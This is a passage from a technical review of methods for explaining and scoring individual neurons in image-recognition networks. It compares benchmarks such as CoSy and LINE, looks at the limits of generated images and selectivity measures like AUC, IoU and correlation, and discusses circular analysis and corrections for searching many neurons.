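
Zaigrajew and colleagues evaluated LINE on CoSy with 100 neurons from each of six networks. LINE had an average AUC of 0.95 and an average MAD of 3.71, compared with 0.84 and 2.74 for CLIP-Dissect, 0.82 and 1.81 for INVERT, and 0.76 and 2.06 for Describe-and-Dissect, which captions cropped images and summarises the captions with a language model. LINE was also the only method with an average AUC above 0.8 in every layer tested, including the earliest. But because its search starts from the names of objects and animals, a high score in an early layer could mean that it has found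 an object with the right colour or texture.

The size of the improvement depends heavily on which scores for the older programs one uses. Four networks appear in both studies:

| Network and training images | CLIP-Dissect, 2024 | INVERT, 2024 | CLIP-Dissect, 2026 | INVERT, 2026 | LINE, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
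| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| ResNet50, Places365 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.94 |

LINE beats the better of the two older programs by 0.05 to 0.15 when compared with the 2026 scores. Against the 2024 scores, it leads by 0.05 on ViT-B/16, 0.04 on ResNet18 and 0.01 on one ResNet50 network, and ties on the other ResNet50. The studies sampled different neurons, but that is unlikely to explain all of the drop.

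Vocabulary probably explains much of the difference in scores. Zaigrajew and colleagues found that the original benchmark had raised the programs' scores by adding ImageNet and Places365 class names to their default lists, so they removed these additions for fairness. This left CLIP-Dissect with only common English words, while LINE still started from ImageNet class names. INVERT had the same ImageNet names as LINE, but could no longer use scene names on a network trained to recognise scenes. It is less clear why INVERT also did worse on the ImageNet networks.

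More than half of LINE's average gain over CLIP-Dissect comes from its first step. When LINE returns the best phrase on its initial scoreboard, without any new phrases from the language model, its average AUC is 0.90. The language model's proposals raise this to 0.95 and supply the winning phrase for about a quarter of neurons.

LINE and CoSy also share an image generator, SDXL, so LINE could be finding phrases that work especially well with it. When Zaigrajew and colleagues replaced SDXL with FLUX, another generator, in LINE but kept SDXL in the benchmark, the average AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.93. The shared generator therefore helps LINE, but accounts for only a small part of its lead.

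The researchers also ran a test without generated images. They used SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, to rate how well each real photograph matched the phrase, then correlated these ratings with the neuron's activations. LINE had the highest average correlation, but it was only 0.047. Describe-and-Dissect averaged 0.041 and scored higher than LINE on both Places365 networks. So a phrase can produce pictures that strongly activate a neuron but still predict very little of how the neuron responds to an ordinary set of photographs.

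### Other comparisons with generated images

Several other studies have kept the generated images but changed what they compare them with. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), the comparison is with images of every other label on the list. If A(k) is the neuron's mean activation on generated images of label k, the label's score is:

(A(k) − lowest A) / (highest A − lowest A)

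Suppose a neuron averages 3.0 on sailboats, 2.8 on motorboats and 0.2 on dogs, the lowest average for any label. "Sailboat" scores 1 and "motorboat" scores 0.93. These scores show that the two labels fit the neuron almost equally well, which a comparison with random photographs could easily miss. But some label always scores 1, even if the neuron responds weakly to everything on the list.

*Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) used random photographs as controls but also reported a second measure, the mean activation on generated images as a fraction of the neuron's highest activation on real ones. The method compares a neuron's most activating images with similar images that activate it weakly, and chooses a label that fits the difference. Using only an existing list of labels, it had an average AUC of 0.87, matching the best competing method. But on ResNet50,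 images generated from its labels reached an average of only 34% of the neuron's maximum activation. Generated images can activate a neuron more than most random photographs do and still activate it far less than the real images it responds to most.

The second measure exposed a misleading label for one unit. Nearly all the photographs that activated it most contained a spider, and several programs labelled it "spider" or "garden spider". Images generated from those labels activated it only weakly, but images generated from "spider web" activated it strongly. Generated images can catch this kind of mistake when they show the labelled object without the accompanying object that activates the unit.

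### What the generator leaves out and adds

A low score can mean that the phrase is wrong or that the generator cannot draw it. During the search that ended in "weightlifting", LINE's language model proposed "weighted axis" on the grounds that dumbbells and barbells both have weights attached to a central bar. The phrase is a fair description of a barbell, but it scored 0.16, while "barbell" scored 0.62. Small changes in wording also affected the score. "Heavy bar" scored 0.18 and "weight bar" scored 0.64.

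Kopf and colleagues recognise that generators struggle with abstract phrases, but argue that this is partly because the explanations are poor, since people should be able to understand them. This argument is persuasive for "similar patterns" but much less so for "white areas", which anyone can understand and which might be exactly right for a neuron in an early layer. CoSy therefore favours programs that name objects, regardless of what the neuron detects.

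The rest of the prompt also matters. Kopf and colleagues used CLIP to measure how closely generated images resembled real ones of the same class. With SDXL, the close-up prompt worked best for ImageNet, with an average similarity of 0.72, while "a painting of" gave 0.64. For the scenes in Places365, "photo of" worked best at 0.64, and the close-up prompt gave 0.63. For ordinary class names, any sensible request for a photograph seems to work about equally well.

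Generated images still resemble real photographs only to a limited extent, however. Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability*, compared real and generated images of 41 concepts, including textures, materials and objects. For each concept they computed two directions in a network's activations, one using real images of the concept and one using generated images. Each direction pointed from the average for unrelated images to the average for concept images. They then measured the cosine similarity of the two directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. The average similarity for each of three generators was between 0.54 and 0.59. Similarity varied widely by concept, and was between 0.71 and 0.87 for "honeycombed" but between 0.33 and 0.49 for "grass".

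The earlier finding that output neurons respond alike to real and generated images concerns a different part of the network, so it need not conflict with this one. Training reduces an output neuron's sensitivity to lighting, style and setting as far as possible. Astolfi and colleagues examined the last convolutional layers, which may still contain much of that information. CoSy's benchmark also scores neurons before the output, so the finding about output neurons may not fully apply to the neurons it is meant to cover.

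Generated images of a concept are also less varied than real ones. Astolfi and colleagues found an average CLIP similarity of 0.74 between real images of the same concept, and 0.86 to 0.91 between generated ones. If a generator always draws a sailboat from the side in bright sunshine, a neuron that responds only to that view will score highly for "sailboat". Even without this problem, AUC and MAD tend to favour explanations that are too narrow, according to Oikarinen and colleagues.

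Generators also add things that the phrase doesn't mention. Images generated for "sailboat" will usually include water. The invented neuron that responded to open sea but not to a sailboat on a trailer would get a very high AUC for "sailboat", because nearly all the generated images would contain sea and few of the ImageNet controls would. Close-up prompts leave less room for scenery, but the prompts in LINE include wide-angle and aerial views, and the template that Astolfi and colleagues use for objects specifies a natural setting.

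*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways to describe features that a small auxiliary network had extracted from the activations of larger vision models. In the first, a language model described a feature based on the images that activated it most, with the active regions highlighted. In the second, called steering, the researchers gave the model a blank image, artificially switched the feature on and asked the model what was in the image.

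One comparison covered the 300 features on which the two methods differed most in how well the described object matched the active regions. For InternVL3, one of the vision models, the descriptions based on highlighted images named an animal instead of the background for 125 of these features. Steering never made this mistake. But across all features, steering had the lower AUC at separating generated images from random ImageNet photographs, 0.66 compared with 0.78.

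Steering may give worse descriptions of other features, but the test is also poor at detecting a mistake that steering avoids, which is describing objects that the feature doesn't respond to. For one feature, steering produced a description of intertwined branches with dark berries, while the most activating images led to "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms". An image generator given the second description will draw the branch along with the bird, so the description can score highly even if the feature responds only to branches. Showing that the bird is irrelevant would require images of birds without branches and branches without birds.

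## Which measures of selectivity can be trusted?

A neuron can look like an excellent detector by one measure and a poor one by another, even when both use the same images. Gale and colleagues found large disagreements of this kind in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. They ran about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through the network, kept the 721,536 it classified correctly, and compared several measures on 5,210 neurons in its last three hidden layers. AlexNet is now mainly of historical interest, but researchers still use many of these measures on newer models.

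### The Monarch butterfly neuron

Three of the measures work as follows:

- Precision is the largest share of a neuron's 60 most activating images that belongs to a single class. It is the concept share with the threshold set just below the 60th image. An earlier study by Zhou and colleagues, which used human raters instead of class labels, called a neuron an object detector if this share was above 0.75.
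- The class-conditional mean index compares the neuron's average activation on one class, μ₁, with its average on all other images, μ₀. The formula is (μ₁ − μ₀)/(μ₁ + μ₀), which gives 0 if the averages are equal and 1 if no image outside the class activates the neuron.
- Informedness is the hit rate minus the false alarm rate. Gale and colleagues tried every class and every threshold and kept the highest value.

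Unit 1199 in layer fc6 scores very high on the first two measures. Of the 60 images that activate it most, 59 are Monarch butterflies, so its precision is 0.98. Its mean index is 0.92, which means its average activation is 24 times as high on Monarchs as on other images.

Of the 60 images that activate the neuron most, 59 show Monarchs, but these are less than 5% of the 1,241 Monarchs in the collection. The activations of the others cover the rest of the neuron's range, and 72 Monarchs don't activate it at all. Someone who looked only at the top 60 images would wrongly conclude that the neuron detects butterflies almost perfectly.

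Lowering the threshold includes more Monarchs but also many more images of other things. The neuron's highest informedness is 0.82, and Gale and colleagues report that more than 99% of the images above the corresponding threshold are not Monarchs. They call this a false alarm rate, although it is a share of the images above the threshold, not of the images without butterflies.

The figure is also slightly too high to be consistent with their other numbers. Because 5.8% of the Monarchs have zero activation, the hit rate is at most 94.2% at any threshold above zero. With an informedness of 0.82, the false alarm rate is then at most 12.2%. At those rates, about 88,000 of the 720,295 other images and 1,169 Monarchs would be above the threshold, so at most 98.7% of the images above it can show something else. For the neuron with the highest informedness in the study, they also report more than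 99%, but a similar calculation gives a limit of about 98%. These corrections are small, and if the true figures are near the limits, nearly all the images above either threshold are still false alarms.

An informedness of 0.82 normally implies an AUC of at least 0.91, so the butterfly neuron would probably rank high in a screen based on AUC.

The mean index is the least reliable of the three measures. In layer fc7, 1,487 of the 2,239 neurons tested had an index above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. Many neurons output zero for most images, so μ₀ is tiny and even a modest average on one class produces a high index. One neuron scored 0.81 for both maypoles and chainsaws, while the most common class among its top images was orangutans. The index can also be far too low. A neuron that output 0.9 for every image of one class and 0.8 for every other image would separate them perfectly,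 but its index would be only 0.06.

Gale and colleagues conclude that AlexNet has no object detectors in these layers. Part of their evidence comes from a strict measure, the share of a class's images that activate the neuron more strongly than any image from another class. The best neuron scored 8%, again for Monarchs. A single odd or mislabelled photograph among more than 700,000 could greatly lower this score, but results were also poor when they allowed 5% of the images above the threshold to come from other classes. They accept that how selective a neuron must be to count as a detector is partly a question of terminology.

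### Why balanced image sets flatter a neuron

Only about one in 580 images in the AlexNet study shows a monarch butterfly. A neuron can therefore respond to most monarchs and only a small fraction of the other images, even though most of the images it responds to don't show a monarch.

Suppose a neuron is active for 95% of concept images and 1% of other images. In a test with 1,000 of each, it is active for 950 concept images and 10 controls, so the concept share (the fraction of activating images that show the concept) is 99%. In a collection of a million images where one in a thousand shows the concept, it is active for 950 concept images and 9,990 others. The concept share is now 8.7%, although the neuron's response rates are the same.

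Other measures divide into those that depend on how common the concept is and those that don't:

| Measure | Half the images show the concept | One in 1,000 shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| False alarm rate | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Informedness | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| AUC | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Concept share | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| F1 | 0.97 | 0.16 |
| Correlation | 0.89 | 0.12 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the hit rate and the concept share, so it is low if either is low. The correlation is Pearson's coefficient between the neuron's activations and the image labels, which are 1 for images that show the concept and 0 for all others.

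The values for AUC and correlation assume that both groups of activations follow normal distributions with equal spread. A hit rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 1% then require an effect size d of 3.97. If a fraction p of the images show the concept, the correlation is:

r = d / √(d² + 1/(p(1 − p)))

The correlation falls so far because the term 1/(p(1 − p)) rises from 4, when half the images show the concept, to about 1,001, when one in a thousand does.

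The four measures in the top rows describe how the neuron responds to a given kind of image, so they help predict what will happen when someone shows the model a sailboat. The others also reflect what a researcher can infer from the neuron being active, which matters more for explaining the model's behaviour on ordinary images.

Screens with balanced sets address only the first question. If a concept appears in one of every thousand images, then under the table's assumptions, a neuron with a hit rate of 95% and a selectivity score S of 0.999, the lowest in Bocini's thesis, would have a concept share of only about 25%.

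### Network Dissection and the bus neurons

Intersection over union (IoU) also takes false alarms into account. It is the number of cases where the neuron is active and the concept is present, divided by the number where at least one of these is true. In the toy example, three of the four sailboats and two of the four controls were above the threshold, so the IoU is 3/(4 + 2), or 0.5. With ten copies of each control, it falls to 3/(4 + 20), or 0.125.

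Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, applies IoU to pixels. It uses Broden, a collection of 60,000 images whose pixels are labelled with the objects, parts, materials, colours and textures they show. The method compares the region where a channel is active with the region that shows a concept. If the IoU is above 0.04, the channel counts as a detector for that concept.

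This threshold is low. If the two regions are the same size, an IoU of 0.04 means only about 8% of each overlaps the other. Some leniency is reasonable because activation maps are much coarser than object outlines, but a channel can pass while responding mostly to other things.

Gale and colleagues checked 49 channels that Network Dissection had identified as bus detectors, in two versions of GoogLeNet and one of VGG-16. They used 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 of them from the three bus classes. In the GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, the channel with the highest IoU for buses (0.11) had no buses among its 100 most activating images. It was active for 99.0% of buses, but also for 82.4% of other images. Of the 49 channels, the one with the most buses in its top 100 had 58, although its IoU was only 0.08.

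The objection is persuasive against calling such a channel a "detector". But a channel with 58 buses in its top 100 images still has a very strong preference for them, since 100 randomly chosen images would contain only 0.3 buses on average. Some apparent false alarms may contain buses, because ImageNet gives each photograph only one label and a street scene labelled "traffic light" could have a bus in the background, but this could hardly explain a figure like 82.4%.

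Network Dissection tests whether a channel is active in the right part of the picture, while Gale and colleagues test whether strong activity anywhere in the picture indicates a bus. If a channel responds to large windows, its activity could overlap with many buses and still be stronger for greenhouses.

### Explanations that are too narrow or too broad

Oikarinen and colleagues compared 18 measures, including most of those above, within a single framework. Each measure takes two lists with one entry per image. One list contains the neuron's activations, and the other contains either labels for whether each image shows the concept or the probability that it does.

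They illustrate the problem with a neuron that responds only to pets. The test images show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the neuron is active for the dogs and the cat:

| Explanation | Concept share | Hit rate | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The hit rate can't distinguish "pet" from "dog" or "cat", because every dog and every cat activates the neuron. The concept share can't distinguish "pet" from "animal", because every image that activates the neuron shows an animal. Only IoU identifies "pet" as the best explanation. (Oikarinen and colleagues call the concept share recall, not precision.)

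Two tests extend the idea to real neurons, each starting with the concept that best fits a neuron. The Missing Labels Test removes the concept label from a random half of the images that have it, which simulates an explanation that is too narrow. The Extra Labels Test adds the label to random images until the number of labelled images doubles, which simulates an explanation that is too broad.

A good measure should give a lower score after either change. Oikarinen and colleagues counted how often the score fell by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. A measure passed if its score fell this far more than 90% of the time in both tests, for real neurons and for simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly.

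They also tried the measures on neurons with known concepts, mostly output neurons. They scored every pairing of a neuron with a candidate label and checked how well the scores separated correct pairs from incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect and random guessing is close to 0. The table gives the results for real neurons:

| Measure | Score fell after removing labels | Score fell after adding labels | Separation of correct and incorrect labels |
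|---|---|---|---|
| Concept share | 98.7% | 0.0% | 0.67 |
| Hit rate | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0.80 |
| AUC, as used in CoSy | 52.8% | 100.0% | 0.76 |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% | 0.70 |
| Informedness | 64.2% | 99.5% | 0.81 |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | 0.72 |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | 0.84 |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | 0.87 |
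| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.88 |

Only the last five passed. Oikarinen and colleagues call CoSy's version of AUC "Inverse AUC". They list informedness as inverse balanced accuracy, which is (informedness + 1)/2. CoSy divides the mean activation difference by the standard deviation of the controls, but Oikarinen and colleagues don't.

Accuracy is the share of images on which the neuron's activity matches the label. For a rare concept, nearly all of these matches are images where the neuron is inactive and the concept is absent, so accuracy is high for almost any explanation. AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve.

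AUC fails because control images that show the concept lower its maximum only in proportion to their share of the controls. Suppose a neuron responds equally to every image of a concept and to nothing else, and a researcher removes half of the concept's labels. The unlabelled concept images join the controls, where they tie with the labelled ones. AUC falls from 1 to 0.974 if the concept is in 10% of all images, to 0.9975 if it is in 1%, and to 0.99975 if it is in 0.1%. IoU falls from 1 to 0.5 in all three cases.

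The cut-off of 0.001 is arbitrary, and a smaller one would let AUC pass for somewhat rarer concepts. But AUC would still fail for concepts that are rare enough, because the drop in AUC approaches zero as concepts become rarer. A real neuron that responds to all boats could therefore get almost the same AUC for "sailboat" as for "boat", and small differences between the generated images could easily decide which concept ranked higher as an explanation.

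Because removing labels at random may not resemble choosing too narrow a word, Oikarinen and colleagues also replaced the random subsets with real subclasses from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy. The result for AUC was similar, with its score falling for only 54% of the neurons tested.

The last column of the table is a reason not to treat the pass mark as a sharp division. The hit rate and informedness fail, but they separate correct labels from incorrect ones about as well as IoU and F1, which pass. Most of the incorrect labels in this test were probably very different from the correct ones, so a measure could do well by ruling out "teapot" for a boat neuron, even if it couldn't distinguish "boat" from "sailboat".

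IoU and F1 have the same value in that column because they always rank explanations in the same order. F1 is 2 × IoU/(1 + IoU), which rises whenever IoU does.

Passing doesn't guarantee that a measure is reliable either. Cosine similarity is calculated like correlation, but without first subtracting the mean from each list. When Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation in a network trained on bird photographs, the cosine score for separating correct and incorrect labels fell from 0.90 to 0.04, while the scores for the other measures didn't change. Correlation is the safer choice because a constant shift has no functional importance: the next layer can cancel it out.

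### Neurons that respond to several unrelated things

A narrow explanation is especially misleading if a neuron responds to several things that have nothing in common. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

Suppose a neuron responds equally strongly to every picture of a lizard, a train or an umbrella, and to nothing else. Each of the three appears in one of every thousand images, and no image contains more than one of them. If a researcher tests "lizard" against all the other images, only 0.2% of the controls activate the neuron, so the AUC is 0.999. Testing "train" or "umbrella" gives the same score. Each result is good evidence that the neuron is selective for the tested concept, but that concept alone is a poor explanation of the neuron because it leaves out the other two.

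The measures that passed the label tests show the problem. For "lizard" alone, the concept share and the IoU are both 0.33, and the correlation is 0.58. For "lizard, train or umbrella", all three measures are 1. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore consider a single-concept explanation of such a neuron too narrow.

If half of the controls were trains, the AUC for "lizard" would fall to 0.75, but a researcher who knew to include trains would already know what was wrong with the explanation.

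Looking at the most activating images may not show whether a neuron is selective. If lizards activated a neuron just slightly more than trains and umbrellas did, the top 60 images could all be lizards, giving it a perfect precision score. Trains and umbrellas would appear further down the ranking, where few researchers look. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* similarly argues that labelling neurons only by their extreme activations works well enough for many purposes but misses valuable information about how they behave.

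### Correlation with human labels

Correlation may be the better measure, but few studies use it with human labels, mainly because of the cost. To calculate it exactly, people must check every image for the concept, including the great majority that don't contain it. At 0.4 cents per judgement, having three people check each of the 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set costs $600 for one explanation of one neuron.

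Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, reduced the cost in two ways. Their first technique selects images likely to have a large effect on the correlation. SigLIP, the CLIP-like model that also appeared in the LINE study, estimates whether each image shows the concept. Images are more likely to go to human raters if the neuron's activation and SigLIP's estimate are both far from average.

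This selection would distort the result without a correction. In the label tests, correlation failed when half the sample came from a neuron's most activating images and half was random. The new method therefore weights each image to cancel out the selection, so an image that was ten times as likely to be chosen as under random sampling counts a tenth as much.

The second technique deals with mistakes by raters. The published version of the study, *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026), estimates that workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, give the wrong answer about 23% of the time. For rare concepts, these errors cause the same problem as a neuron with too many false alarms. Suppose 50 of 50,000 images show a concept, and three people rate each image, making errors independently at that rate. A majority vote would find about 43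 of the 50 but also wrongly include about 6,700 other images.

The researchers instead used Bayes' rule to estimate the probability that an image shows the concept. They started with a prior probability, which could be the same for every image or come from SigLIP, and updated it with each rating. With a prior of 5% and an error rate of 23%, two yes votes out of three raise the probability to only 15% and three out of three raise it to 66%, whereas a majority vote would treat the image as certain to show the concept in both cases.

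The 2025 version estimated that evaluating 1,000 pairs of neurons and explanations would cost $108,000 with random sampling and majority votes, and that the two techniques together would reach similar accuracy for $720. The 2026 version estimated a smaller reduction from the same baseline method, from about $90,000 to $2,160. It used a higher estimate of the error rate (23% instead of 13%), twice as many images per neuron (180) and three raters per image instead of two. Labelling every image would cost about $600,000.

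The researchers used the method to compare five programs on 100 neurons from each of two ImageNet networks, ResNet-50 and ViT-B-16. Linear Explanations did best. It can describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat, but in this test each program could give only one concept or description per neuron. The researchers suggest it did best because only it was designed to explain the whole range of activations, not just the highest ones. MAIA, in which a language model runs its own experiments by generating and editing images, did no better than simpler methods.

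The winning version of Linear Explanations learns from SigLIP's labels, and the prior for the human ratings also came from SigLIP, which may have given Linear Explanations an advantage. In the 2025 version of the paper, which also reports results with the same prior for every image, Linear Explanations still came first, but by a smaller margin (0.178 to 0.158 on ResNet-50, and 0.151 to 0.123 on ViT-B-16). Each lead is only slightly larger than its standard error, so the human ratings alone are weak evidence that it is the best program.

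The best average correlations in *Beyond Top Activations* were only about 0.2. How selective a neuron with that correlation is depends on how common the concept is. Under the assumptions behind the earlier formula, a correlation of 0.2 corresponds to an AUC of 0.69 for a concept in 10% of images and 0.93 for a concept in 1%. A neuron could therefore have a low correlation with a rare concept and still easily pass a typical screen.

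Part of the shortfall probably comes from limiting each explanation to one concept. In an automated comparison where SigLIP supplied all the labels, a version of Linear Explanations that learns from class labels had an average correlation of 0.18 on ResNet-50 with one concept per neuron, and 0.29 with an average of 4.4 concepts. INVERT improved from 0.19 to 0.23 when it could combine three concepts. One would expect these gains if many of the neurons respond to several things, although longer explanations are harder to understand.

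### When AUC is still useful

AUC fails the Missing Labels Test because it barely reacts to missing labels, but this is useful when labels are incomplete, as they are for CoSy's control photographs. Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge this but advise against relying on such a measure alone. They suggest measuring the hit rate with generated images and the concept share with human raters, then combining the two into F1.

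AUC also doesn't require a threshold, unlike IoU, F1 and the concept share. The best threshold varies between neurons, and a poor choice can give a selective neuron a low score. Correlation doesn't require a threshold either, but it is sensitive to extreme values. In the toy example, raising the top sailboat activation from 3.5 to 35 lowers the correlation from 0.62 to 0.42, while AUC stays the same.

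AUC is also useful for a first pass over thousands of neurons because it doesn't depend on the concept's frequency. A researcher can use 30 images each of sailboats and fires without knowing how common either is, and the resulting AUCs will be comparable if the controls are equally difficult. Rankings by AUC and by correlation can also be similar. CLIP-Dissect, INVERT and Describe-and-Dissect finished in that order in the LINE study, which used AUC, and in the automated comparison in *Beyond Top Activations*, which used correlation.

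A high AUC from a small screen is still weak evidence of what an active neuron means. Measuring the false alarm rate on a large general sample would provide much of the missing information, because a researcher can combine it with the hit rate to calculate the concept share for any concept frequency. If a concept appears in one of every thousand images and the hit rate is 95%, the concept share exceeds one half only when the false alarm rate is below about 0.1%.

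Thirty control images aren't enough to show that a neuron's false alarm rate is below 0.1%. Even if none of them exceeds the activation threshold, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 10%, in which case only about 1% of the images that activate the neuron would show the concept. To be reasonably confident that the rate is below 0.1%, a researcher would need about 3,000 random control images without a single false alarm.

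## Can the search itself make neurons look selective?

A researcher who scores 2,560 neurons on a small set of images and reports the highest score can get a high number even if none of the neurons is related to the concept. Every score depends partly on chance, and the highest one is usually inflated by it. The same neuron would score lower on new images, but this drop can't be seen using only the images on which it was selected.

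### How high chance can go

Suppose a researcher has ten sailboat images and ten control images, and a neuron's activations are unrelated to whether an image shows a sailboat. If the 20 images are ranked by activation and there are no ties, the sailboats can occupy 20!/(10! × 10!) = 184,756 different sets of positions, all equally likely.

An AUC of at least 0.92 means that the control has the higher activation in at most eight of the 100 sailboat–control pairs. The numbers of orders with 0 through 8 such pairs are 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 15 and 22, which add up to 67. The probability is therefore 67/184,756, or about 1 in 2,760.

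An AUC of 0.92 would be strong evidence of selectivity in a neuron the researcher had picked in advance. But among 2,560 neurons unrelated to the concept, about 0.9 are expected to score that high by chance. Correlations between neurons don't change this expected number. If the neurons are independent, the chance that at least one reaches 0.92 is about 60%.

| Images in each set | Standard deviation of AUC by chance | Typical best AUC of 2,560 unrelated neurons |
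|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.19 | 1.00, with about ten neurons tied |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.92 |
| 30 | 0.075 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.041 | 0.64 |

Trying more concepts has the same effect as trying more neurons. With ten images in each set and ten concepts, about nine neuron-concept pairs would reach 0.92 by chance.

These figures are probably too low for real images, because they assume the two sets differ only by chance in everything the neuron responds to. Sailboat photographs contain more blue than most controls, so a neuron that responds to blue will score well however many images the researcher uses. When Kopf and colleagues gave output neurons random labels, the AUCs varied about five times as widely as expected from chance alone. With a spread that wide, the best of 2,560 neurons would probably have an AUC close to 1.

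### Choosing and testing on the same data

Neuroscientists call this problem circular analysis, or double dipping. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues checked 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008. They found at least one circular analysis in 57 of them (42%), and another 20 gave too little information to tell. They don't think all of these papers were wrong, since the distortion may often be small and the main claim may not depend on it. But they call circularity "the error that beautifies results", because it tends to make findings look more like what the researchers hoped for.

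One of their examples shows how large the distortion can be. Volunteers in a scanner looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers selected voxels (small cubes of brain tissue) whose activity differed between any two conditions. They tested whether a simple classifier could use those voxels to identify the kind of object and the task. It was right more than 90% of the time for both, compared with 50% for guessing. When they replaced the recordings with random numbers, the classifier did equally well.

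The researchers had trained the classifier on odd-numbered scanning runs and tested it on even-numbered ones, but they had already used all the runs to choose the voxels. After they corrected this mistake, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. In the real data, accuracy at identifying the task also fell to chance, but accuracy at identifying the kind of object fell only to about 75%. Avoiding the same mistake in an image model means setting aside the held-out images before ranking any neurons.

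Circular analysis can also distort a real effect. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to C and D. They located the region by comparing A with D, then used the same data to compare A with B. In 20 of 100 simulations, the region showed a significant preference for A at the 5% level, when it should have done so in only about five. Similarly, a neuron that responds equally to all boats will tend to look like a sailboat neuron if a researcher selects it for its high activations on 30 particular sailboat photographs, then compares those same photographs with new pictures of motorboats.

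Selection also exaggerates the scores of neurons that really are selective. Suppose 100 neurons all have a true effect size of 2.0 for sailboats, equivalent to an AUC of 0.92. With 30 images in each set, the measured effect size has a standard deviation of about 0.32. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 100 measurements will be about 2.8, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.98. On new images, that neuron's expected AUC is 0.92.

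Sorting neurons into groups can cause a similar error. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for when writing or reviewing* gives an example in which researchers find no overall change in a population of neurons after a manipulation, so they group the neurons by their activity beforehand. The neurons that started with low activity appear to have become more active. Random variation would produce this result, because some of those neurons had low readings only by chance.

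### Why all ten CLIP neurons score about 1

The scores in Bocini's thesis are too high to be due to luck. With 30 images in each set and normally distributed activations, the best of 2,560 unrelated neurons would have an effect size of about 1. Searching through a million concepts would raise this only to about 2. The Trump neuron's effect size is 8.36, so it responds to some difference between the two sets of images.

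Selection helps explain why the ten scores are nearly identical. Bocini's pre-screening favoured neurons with a selectivity score S close to 1, and in that range the formula for S turns large differences in effect size into tiny differences in S. An effect size of 5 gives an S of 0.9998, and an effect size of 8.36 gives a value that differs from 1 only in the ninth decimal place.

Nine of the ten neurons have an S of 1.000, and the raised-hand neuron has 0.999. The standard deviation across all ten is 0.00023, which matches nine neurons at 1 and one at about 0.9993, so nearly all the variation may come from the raised-hand neuron.

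The measurement error in S is much larger than the variation between neurons. Bocini repeatedly resampled the data and found standard errors of 0.003 to 0.008, at least 13 times the standard deviation between neurons. Repeating the analysis with a different random seed changed S by 0.001 on average, more than four times that standard deviation. S therefore can't be used to rank these neurons. Effect sizes would separate them better, but the thesis gives one only for the Trump neuron.

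Bocini notes that S has reached its ceiling and argues for combining it with other measures for that reason. A combined score explained about 20 percentage points more of the variation in how well people recognised the concepts than S did alone. But this comparison is unfair to S, because choosing only highly selective neurons had already removed almost all of the variation in S. A fair comparison would need to include neurons with low and middling values of S.

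### Checking the result of a search

The simplest check is to score the chosen neurons on held-out images. If a high score was mostly luck, it will fall. Held-out images also make it easier to allow for the number of neurons tested. A common method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With ten images in each set and 2,560 neurons, a 5% level becomes about 0.00002, and a neuron needs an AUC of at least 0.99 to pass. If the researcher then tests only the ten best neurons on ten new images of each kind, the correction covers only ten tests, and an AUC of 0.84 is enough.

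The correction should also cover every concept the researcher tried, including unsuccessful ones. With ten concepts, 2,560 neurons and ten images in each set, even a perfect AUC of 1 would not be significant after correction. With 30 images in each set, the required AUC is about 0.83. Correction also matters for tests on held-out images. The SUN2012 "pole, handrail" neuron passed with a p-value of 0.027, but it was one of 32 neurons tested, so a Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below 0.0016.

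Bonferroni can be too strict when neurons are correlated. Permuting the labels avoids this problem because it keeps the neurons' actual activations, and therefore the correlations between them. The researcher randomly reassigns the labels "concept" and "control" among the images, repeats the whole search and records the best score. After 999 repeats, a score from the original labels that is higher than all the recorded scores has a p-value of 0.001.

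Quian Quiroga and colleagues made a similar comparison for each unit, checking its AUC against those for 99 random sets of pictures. An unrelated unit has a 1% chance of passing this test. With one test for each of the 132 responsive units, you would expect one or two to pass by chance, but 51 passed.

None of these checks can show that a neuron responds to sailboats rather than to blue. Permuting the labels mixes the blue images into both groups, so the real score of a neuron that responds to blue will easily exceed its permuted scores. The neuron will also score well on held-out images from the same web search. Repeating the search with a different collection of images is a harder test. Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, found that two standard sets of test images identified very different groups of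 selective units in trained networks.

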